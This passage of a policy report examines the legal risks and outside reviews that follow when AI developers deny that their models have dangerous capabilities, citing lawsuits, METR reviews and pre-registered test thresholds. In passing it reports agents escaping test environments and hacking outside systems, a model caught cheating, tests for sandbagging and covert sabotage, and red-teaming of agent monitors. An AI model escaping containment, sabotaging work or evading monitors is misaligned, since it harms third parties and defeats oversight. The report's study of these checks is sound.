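The accusation about the framework may carry more legal risk for OpenAI than the one about autonomy. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the good-faith exception covers only statements. If OpenAI misread its own rule, good faith would not by itself excuse the violation.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the model had become public by early December. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 demands little of a company, which picks its own safety plan and may change it, but has to follow it and be honest about it. When a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold and then truthfully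 state that its model doesn't meet it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet used either against a developer. Singer and colleagues describe both laws as inspired by SB 53.

In New York, developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about their safety documents. The state then rewrote much of the Act to follow California's law.

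A developer that has convinced itself its model lacks dangerous capabilities can say so without violating a ban on knowing falsehoods. Under California's wording, it must also have had reasonable grounds for the statement.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A claimant could later use an auditor's records to show what a developer knew when it denied that its model had a capability, which is often the hardest thing to prove.

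### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose much larger fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In the decision model, if a wrong denial were certain to bring a $600 million fine, the developer's cut-off would fall from 25 to about 19 percent.

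To fine a provider under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must find that it acted "intentionally or negligently". The offences include supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to the Commission. A misleading system card isn't automatically an offence of this kind, because the developer addresses it to the public. But providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce the serious risks they pose, so the Commission could fine a developer for negligent testing without proving that anyone made a false statement.

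On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked outside systems. The investigations would therefore concern how the companies contain and test their models, not whether they understated what the models can do. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If the investigations go ahead, the Commission can demand documents about the models, and a misleading answer would itself be an offence.

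### Consumer protection and the suits against OpenAI

Much older laws against deceiving customers also apply to AI companies. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Despite the word "fraudulent", the state doesn't have to prove intent, only that the practice was likely to deceive members of the public. The law also covers statements made outside advertisements. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories.

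The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but the total can be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

The Federal Trade Commission polices "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and also doesn't have to prove intent, though it usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first offence. Its best-known cases about AI abilities concern exaggeration. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the commission found that it had never tested whether the product performed like a human lawyer.

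Consumer law is better suited to exaggerated claims about a model's capabilities than to false denials of dangerous ones, because the deception has to matter to customers. Someone who buys a chatbot to write emails may not care whether it could also help a stranger make a virus, and most victims of such a weapon would never have been customers. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its network could more credibly claim that it would have acted differently had it known how well the agent could hack.

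California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, relying on the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges OpenAI's statements about its safeguards. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and the state alleges that the company did neither well enough.

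The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. It does not accuse OpenAI of denying that its models were dangerous.

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court found this misleading, it would be holding that a developer can deceive the public with safety information that is true but incomplete. The same reasoning could apply to a system card that omits the most worrying test. California is seeking penalties from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

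In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, but over harm to chatbot users. Boone reports that the states accuse ChatGPT of hurting children, giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. Florida filed the first state suit on 1 June, naming chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. Its ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $10,000 per violation. OpenAI responded to the later suits by pointing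 to the protections it has built for children.

As reported, none of these suits depends on a capability threshold. But Florida alleges in its Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, that the company suppressed internal safety warnings while reassuring the public. If the case reaches trial, it may show how much weight a court gives to staff who disagreed with their employer's public position.

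### Statements to investors

Anthropic took on a new kind of legal exposure on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. One risk Anthropic lists is that its models could develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

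Once a company's registration statement takes effect, investors who bought the shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if it "contained an untrue statement of a material fact" or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove intent to deceive. Directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability by showing that they were careful, but the company can't. Damages depend mainly on how far the share price falls below the offering price. If a company sells 100 million shares and the price falls to $10 below the offering price because the truth about a model comes out, the company could owe up to $1 billion.

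Section 11 covers only the filing, so it does not cover a denial that appears only in a system card. Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements made anywhere "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security", including the privately sold shares of a company such as OpenAI. But a claimant under this rule must prove that the company intended to deceive or was reckless. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring some cases for negligence, as it did against Boeing.

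Investors can show more easily than ordinary customers that a capability threshold matters to them, because admitting that a model has crossed one may delay the product or shrink its market. But the Securities and Exchange Commission's early AI cases, like the Federal Trade Commission's, were about exaggeration. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. A developer that exaggerated a model's hacking ability for publicity would resemble these firms more closely than a developer that denied the ability.

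A warning can also mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed. Alphabet had warned investors about possible security failures without telling them that it had already found a serious one. A developer that writes that it "may" cross a threshold takes the same risk if its staff have concluded that it already has. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently" meet its AI research threshold, and within days declared that it had. The wording would have been a problem if Anthropic had already reached that conclusion when it told investors this, but there is no public evidence that it had.

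### Statements to the US government

It is a federal crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a "materially false, fictitious, or fraudulent statement" in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The offence applies to anyone, under oath or not, and carries up to five years in prison. Developers now brief federal officials on their models before release, so lying about a test result in one of those briefings could be a crime. A lie in a system card written for the public probably wouldn't be, unless the developer also gave the card to officials for use in a decision.

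A developer that sells to the government can also be liable under the False Claims Act if it knowingly uses a false statement to get paid. The Act's definition of "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and the government can recover three times its losses. Neither law has produced a public case against an AI developer for denying a dangerous capability.

### A denial that the developer's own staff dispute

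Suppose a developer writes in its system card that a new model "does not meet" the company's biology threshold. Of the ten specialists who had assessed the model, six thought it was below the threshold and four thought it was above, but the card doesn't mention the disagreement. A year later, good evidence emerges that the four were right.

| Law | What a claimant would have to prove | How the four dissenters would help |
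|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A material statement about catastrophic risk was false or misleading, and the developer was insincere or unreasonable | Strongly, if managers dismissed them without giving reasons |
| EU AI Act | The developer misled the Commission or tested the model inadequately, at least through negligence | Strongly, if the developer left them out of an answer to the Commission |
| Unfair Competition Law | The statement was likely to deceive the public | Somewhat, if readers would have assumed the experts agreed |
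| Section 11 | The statement was in the share-sale filing and was false or misleading about something important to investors | Somewhat, as evidence that the filing left out an important doubt |
| Rule 10b-5 | The developer also meant to deceive investors or was reckless, and private claimants relied on the statement and lost money | Somewhat, if senior managers knew how serious the doubts were |
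| False statements to government | The developer told federal officials something material that it knew was false | Little, because managers may have believed the six |

Under most of these laws, a claimant would first have difficulty showing that the statement was false. The developer wrote the threshold in words such as "significantly help", so whether a model meets it is partly a matter of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Section 11 over a sincere opinion merely because it turned out to be wrong. They can sue if the company left out facts about how it reached the opinion and the omission makes the statement misleading to a reasonable reader.

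In a similar example, the court said that a company declaring its practices lawful needn't disclose one junior lawyer's doubts when six senior colleagues approved. Omitting the doubts of four specialists out of ten would be harder to defend, particularly if those four knew the most about virology. The claimant would have an even stronger case if managers had asked only those four to reconsider, or had stopped testing after the first reassuring result.

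An email in which an executive wrote "we know it's over the line, but we can't miss the launch" would greatly strengthen the case against a developer under every law in the table that depends on state of mind. People who reach a conclusion because they want it to be true rarely write such emails. The developer can also protect itself easily before publication by adding a sentence to the model card such as "Four of our ten assessors disagreed." It would then be difficult to argue that the card misled anyone about the state of expert opinion. Anthropic is in a better legal position over Claude Opus 4.6 because it published its staff's original answers, even though it later relied on the revised ones.

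### How an admission can be used in court

The same sentence also creates a risk of negligence suits. If the model later helps someone commit an attack, victims who sue will have to show that the harm was foreseeable. Their case would be stronger if the developer had published a statement that four specialists expected the harm, and stronger still if it had made a full concession.

In its suit, California uses OpenAI's own record against it, including the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits ask a court to stop five AI companies from continuing with their most advanced models. They build much of their introduction from statements by the companies and their leaders. They quote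 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's amended filing for investors, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic had good legal reasons to give investors that warning, which its opponents were quoting in another court within days.

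Liability for wrongly denying a dangerous capability and liability for conceding one can cancel each other out. Suppose new laws add $400 million to the cost of a wrong denial in the decision model. The developer's cut-off falls from 25 to about 21 percent ($0.5 billion ÷ $2.4 billion), so it concedes more readily. If conceding also adds an expected $100 million in lawsuits that quote the concession, the cut-off returns to 25 percent ($0.6 billion ÷ $2.4 billion).

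Denying that a model has dangerous capabilities gives a developer little legal protection. Claimants can usually obtain internal test results and messages during a lawsuit, so the developer may have to explain both the danger and its denial. A developer that concedes its model has crossed a capability threshold and then applies strong safeguards can cite them as evidence of reasonable care. If a company has already documented its doubts, an admission probably adds less legal risk than its lawyers fear.

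Legal exposure creates a worse incentive for a company that hasn't yet documented anything. If it fears that its records will become evidence, it may tell staff to raise doubts by phone or decide not to run a test that might reveal a dangerous capability. Laws that punish only knowing falsehoods reward a company for staying ignorant. SB 53 and the AI Act do so less, since a developer can violate them by being unreasonable or negligent, but a regulator still has to find out which tests the developer avoided.

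A developer may also decide to say less. Replying to the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, and that silence is probably safest. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary, but less so for system cards, because SB 53 requires large developers to report their risk assessments when they release a model. For models they use only internally, they send summaries of their assessments to a state office, which keeps the summaries confidential.

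SB 53 can't easily prevent vague wording. Someone could test and disprove the claim that "fewer than 5 percent of novices could complete this step with the model's help." The statement "we have not seen conclusive evidence that the model meets our threshold" is much less informative, but a cautious lawyer would choose it because it is almost impossible to disprove. "Cannot rule out" has the same legal advantage. When OpenAI used that phrase about Astra, however, it also accepted the safeguards that came with the higher rating, which is a better sign of candour than the phrase itself.

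Nobody has measured how much this legal exposure affects what developers publish. The fear of lawsuits has not stopped them from conceding that their models have reached dangerous capability thresholds. In November, OpenAI released two more models rated Critical for cybersecurity, and California sued it that same month for allegedly testing models it knew were dangerous.

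## Outside reviewers and how independent they are

A lawsuit can reveal what a developer knew about a dangerous capability, but usually only after something has gone wrong. An outside reviewer can look at the evidence earlier and has no launch date to meet. Developers now let outsiders test models before release, review finished safety reports and work inside the company. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The table lists these checks from weakest to strongest, although a narrow legal audit could find less than a capable reviewer inside the company.

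| | Testing by invitation | Review of a finished report | Staff inside the company | Audit required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee, only free use of models | Same for METR | Same for METR | Usually the developer |
| Access | The model, for days or weeks | The private report and answers to questions | Internal data, tools and staff | Whatever the law grants |
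| Timing | Before release | Mostly after release | Continuous | Yearly in Illinois |
| Who can block publication | Often the developer | Anthropic could in early 2026 | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, but both can redact | Depends on the law |
| After a bad finding | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | The state can act if the developer broke the law |

Without a legal audit, a reviewer can put pressure on a developer only through publicity, so it matters a great deal who controls publication.

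### Testing by invitation

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR test whether the model could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning caught the model cheating many times and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be failing tests on purpose. A tester who sees only a model's answers would find it much harder to tell a weak model from one that is holding back. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

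OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it. Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions, which covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

Invited testers are best placed to catch poor elicitation, because if they get a much higher score than the developer did from the same model, the developer has to explain the gap. But they may have only a few days to test, and they don't see how the developer's staff argued about the results.

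A developer could also invite several testers and publicise only the reassuring results. If three testers each have an independent 30 percent chance of missing a capability, at least one will miss it 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). There is no public evidence that a developer has done this, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if the developer never announced some of the invitations.

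### Reviewing a finished report

Anthropic's February 2026 policy sets demanding terms for outside reviews. The company picks the reviewer after consulting its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be related to, dating or living with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. The reviewer sees everything in the report that Anthropic can legally share, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Apart from confidential information, the reviewer may publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

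The timing of the outside review is weaker, because the reviewer comments on a decision the executives have already made. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the outside reviewer may receive it up to a week after that. Anthropic says it usually seeks some outside feedback earlier, and eventually wants the full review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

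Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report without a full outside review. Its policy didn't require one because Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the AI research threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Trust could have requested a review anyway but had not. METR later reviewed two sections of the report and published its findings on 20 October and 5 November. In November, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold when Anthropic said they hadn't. A full outside review is therefore compulsory only if Anthropic first concludes that its models have crossed the threshold, which is the judgment that most needs an outside check.

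METR also found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic had thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. But only someone who read both versions could have noticed that the public one left out the uncertainty.

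Reviewers can also ask questions a public reader can't. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Some answers led METR to drop or soften an objection. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in its experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The problems had probably made the model look more capable than it was. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

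METR saw the five passages Anthropic removed from the public version of that report. It agreed that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released part of one.

METR's review of Anthropic's AI research argument, which criticised the staff survey, shows that a bad finding need not lead to much. METR began the review a month after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. METR disclosed that, because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and made no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR judged the published evidence inadequate. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, for instance by correcting its account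 of one employee's answer, but thought the evidence would still be inadequate after those revisions.

A company can hide its refusal more easily if it can leave without the public knowing it took part. METR offered this option in a separate pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored the models. None of the companies could veto the public report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

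Reviewing a finished report is a good way to catch biased interpretation, such as a survey that steers people towards one answer. It is less useful for catching weak testing, unless the reviewer also runs tests, and it can't reveal an alarming result that the developer didn't share.

### Reviewers inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. There are six of them, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, which include the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access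 and more limited rights to publish.

Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. It can't suppress their conclusions, but it can withhold some of their evidence, as it did when it heavily redacted METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research. METR could say that Anthropic had made the redactions and describe some of what was missing. Even a company that may remove only sensitive information can remove most of the argument if the best evidence is sensitive.

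That assessment was far more thorough than a few days of testing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and benchmarks.

Readers can check only part of METR's result and have to trust METR about the rest. On Anthropic's combined benchmark index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. A reader with only these numbers could defend a lower estimate than METR's central one of about two.

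OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had made similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if it keeps a bad finding unpublished until after a launch. Goodfire named Anthropic among its investors in 2025, so one of OpenAI's assessors may have a financial tie to a rival.

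Someone inside the company has the best chance of seeing a test that staff abandoned after a high score, a specialist's overruled objection, or a deadline that cut the testing short. They can also examine models that the company never releases. Short placements have already turned up problems. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

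In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banking, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Bank examiners can't be sent home by the bank, and regulators can order it to fix the problems they find. METR has neither that protection nor that power at Anthropic, so its position depends on Anthropic's continued willingness, or on the embarrassment that expelling it would cause.

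### Auditors for the White House and Illinois

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

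The Illinois law goes further because a large developer can't withdraw from its annual audit when the relationship deteriorates. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors check. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy roughly once a year, but that review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. An audit of that kind could catch a skipped test, a missing report or an unapproved exception, but a developer that followed its own rules could still pass after loosening a threshold or testing a model poorly. The first Illinois audits are also more than a year away, and a yearly audit may come months after a model's release.

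### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

No experiment has tested whether AI reviewers are lenient toward the companies that select them, but one has tested this with environmental auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to have a yearly audit, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's regulator, that changed this for a random half of 473 factories. The experiment assigned auditors to those factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

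The researchers also had independent measurements from the factories that kept the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Their readings were often just below the limit. Auditors under the new terms were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to using more honest firms. Factories audited under the new terms then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

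Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. It still gives a good reason to distrust the arrangement in the White House accord, under which a company hires its own auditor.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can directly measure whether a model would "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A second team can repeat a capability test, or check that the first team's methods work on a model with a known ability, but neither would settle a dispute about what the threshold means. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random, and a regulator that could punish the factories they reported.

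METR also differs from the Gujarat auditors because it takes no fee from Anthropic, which removes one source of pressure. But it is still under pressure to keep its access, which only a handful of companies can provide. A commercial auditor who loses one factory can look for another, but METR would lose much of what it studies if two or three developers stopped cooperating.

### Few experts and valuable secrets

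Developers can reasonably answer that hardly anyone is qualified to do this work. In 2026 METR tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic before release, reviewed Anthropic's reports, and placed staff with both companies. It had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it may be harder to find qualified people than money. If METR has a blind spot, the same mistake could appear in several supposedly separate checks. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

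A strict rule against conflicts of interest would make the shortage worse. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stop reviewing Anthropic if it had to follow accountants' rules. Policy experts also move between independent research and AI companies. Singer and colleagues disclose that one author of their study of California's law has since joined Anthropic, and that one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI.

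Accenture has plenty of staff but a different conflict of interest. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its corporate clients. That business is probably a small part of Accenture's revenue, but it gives the firm a reason not to embarrass Anthropic.

Confidentiality is also a difficulty. A reviewer who knows how a developer trains its models could help a competitor catch up, and may be easier for thieves to attack than the developer. In February, METR (2026) described how it sorts information into six levels of secrecy and uses codenames for unreleased models. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March, and that in May they had probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses.

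This is a better reason to keep secrets from the public than from a government. Mowshowitz accepted the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. Legislators could then check whether the redactions hid anything other than trade secrets, without publishing the secrets.

### Reviewers who need to be invited back

METR has been unusually open about what it does to preserve its access. In the pilot with four companies, it wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships" with them. The need to maintain these relationships was one reason it offered the silent exit, and also led it to challenge relatively few redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings, and it avoided inviting comparisons between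 the companies. It stands by its conclusions. A careful reviewer might drop poorly supported claims anyway, but needing the companies' goodwill gave METR another reason to do so.

METR has published criticism despite depending on access. It rejected Anthropic's evidence in May and questioned the company's denial in November. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration before it studied Anthropic, so it seems to have changed its mind because of the access. But METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, so Anthropic could publish the criticism without withdrawing a product. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded reviewer concludes, days before a launch, that a model is too dangerous to release.

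Even a critical review can make weak evidence look stronger. METR grades a developer's reasoning separately from its conclusion, and in the sabotage review it found significant problems with the reasoning but agreed that the risk was very low. A company could truthfully announce that an independent reviewer had agreed with its assessment, and many people would take this as approval of the tests. But METR based its agreement partly on customers having used Claude Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence doesn't exist when a developer decides whether to release a new model, so agreement reached afterwards is weak evidence that the original decision was sound.

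## Rules that make admitting a capability easier or automatic

An outside reviewer can show that a developer's conclusion is weak, but the developer can usually keep it, and would still lose money by admitting that its model has a dangerous capability. Some proposals limit the developer's discretion, for example by setting the score that counts as crossing the threshold before the test is run. Others leave the judgement to the developer but reduce how much it loses by admitting the capability, or increase how much it loses by wrongly denying it.

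### Deciding beforehand what a score will mean

A developer that publishes a cut-off before testing will find it harder to explain away a score above it. Kaur recommends a version of this, in which developers register their decision criteria. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could enforce "red lines", capability levels at which development must stop, and "yellow lines", beyond which it may continue only with extreme caution. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ask only that developers disclose whether a model exceeds thresholds set in advance, though they would prefer that developers publish the scores too.

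Bowen and colleagues also illustrate how much the cut-off matters. They gave four models questions about dangerous chemistry and treated 60 percent correct as worrying, a cut-off they call arbitrary. GPT-4o and o1 scored 70 to 75 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have counted as worrying too, and with one of 80 percent none of the four would have. Announcing a cut-off early stops the developer from moving it after seeing the score, though it doesn't make an arbitrary number a good one.

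Anthropic partly adopted this approach in its 2025 biology tests, but one cut-off was impossible to reach, and the company did not apply its own rule for intermediate scores. A useful rule needs a reachable cut-off and a stated consequence for every possible score.

### A rule for a hypothetical hacking test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could let an unskilled attacker break into well-defended company networks. Experts agree that a model able to solve half of a certain class of realistic tasks would be dangerous. Before testing, the developer publishes this rule (all the figures are invented):

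- It will test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, on 100 new tasks, with a debugger and ten attempts at each. One success is enough to solve a task.
- Better scaffolds may appear after release, so the cut-off is a success rate of 30 percent instead of 50. The difference is the safety margin.
- Luck also affects the score, so the developer will place the model below the threshold only if it solves 22 tasks or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would score that low less than 5 percent of the time.
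- If the model solves 23 or more, the developer will state that it can't rule out the capability, and will add the safeguards before release.
- Someone checks all 100 tasks for faults before the test. Afterwards, the developer may not remove any.

The model solves 27 tasks. Without the rule, the developer could point out that 27 is far below 50. It could also look for leaked solutions among the 27, find five, and report a score of 22. Under the rule, it has to add the safeguards. It may write a second test with new tasks, but it has to register that test too and publish both results.

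A strict rule like this will sometimes flag a model that is safely below the cut-off. With 400 tasks, the developer could clear a model that solved up to 104 under the same standard of proof, and false alarms would be much rarer.

| True success rate | Chance of an alarm with 100 tasks | Chance of an alarm with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | Almost none |
| 20% | 26% | About 0.1% |
| 25% | 71% | About 30% |
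| 30% | 95% | 95% |

The developer of a weak model therefore has a commercial reason to run a larger test. But it has no commercial reason to improve its elicitation, because better prompts and tools can only raise the score, so the rule must also fix the prompts and tools in advance. A developer could also choose unrealistically hard tasks, so it should show that a model known to have the ability scores high on them. The rule also depends on the experts being right that 50 percent is the dangerous level.

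### Presuming a capability until tests rule it out

Rules could also require developers to assume that a new model is dangerous until they have shown otherwise. Barnett and Thiergart come close to proposing this. They would make each developer publish the assumptions behind its tests and justify them to outside experts. One such assumption is that the developer has considered every way the model could cause harm. If the experts found the justification inadequate, the developer would have to stop. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would require a "very high probability" that the assumptions hold.

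This would matter most where the developer and society in the decision model disagree, because the developer could no longer treat doubt as a reason to deny a capability. But Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify some of these assumptions, such as the assumption that testers have found the full ability of a model that acts on its own. Their rule would stop all work on the most advanced models if it were applied literally today.

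Companies have voluntarily adopted a milder version, in which they add safeguards instead of halting when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT Agent and later with Astra. But the company still decides whether it has ruled the capability out, which allowed Anthropic to treat Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently on similar evidence.

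The main worry about presuming a capability is that developers would raise so many false alarms that people would stop listening. Suppose one new model in 20 is over the cut-off. If a test flags 95 percent of the models over the cut-off and 26 percent of those under it, only 16 percent of its alarms will be correct. If it flags just 2 percent of those under the cut-off, 71 percent will be correct. Combining a presumption with small, crude tests would therefore produce mostly false alarms.

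A warning that is right 16 percent of the time may still justify safeguards. With the decision model's invented costs, society would want them whenever the probability of danger exceeded 2.5 percent. But the public might learn to ignore the warnings, and officials might be slower to act on a real one. There is little sign of this so far. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, it had been rating models High in at least one field for a year, and the announcement still got a great deal of attention. That may be partly because "Critical" was a new word, and the third or fourth such announcement may get less attention.

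False alarms also burden biologists and security staff when filters block their legitimate work, as happened to Hugging Face. A developer can limit this harm by using only cheap, narrow safeguards when it presumes a capability and reserving expensive ones for when it has stronger evidence. It should also say what result would end the presumption. Otherwise the restrictions may remain after the doubt is resolved, and customers will press the company to drop them without any new evidence.

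### Warning levels below the threshold

When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in hacking, the company does more testing and works on safeguards before a model reaches a capability threshold. The company can keep selling the model after announcing an alert, so it has less reason to deny one. The preparation also makes it easier to admit later that a model has reached the capability threshold.

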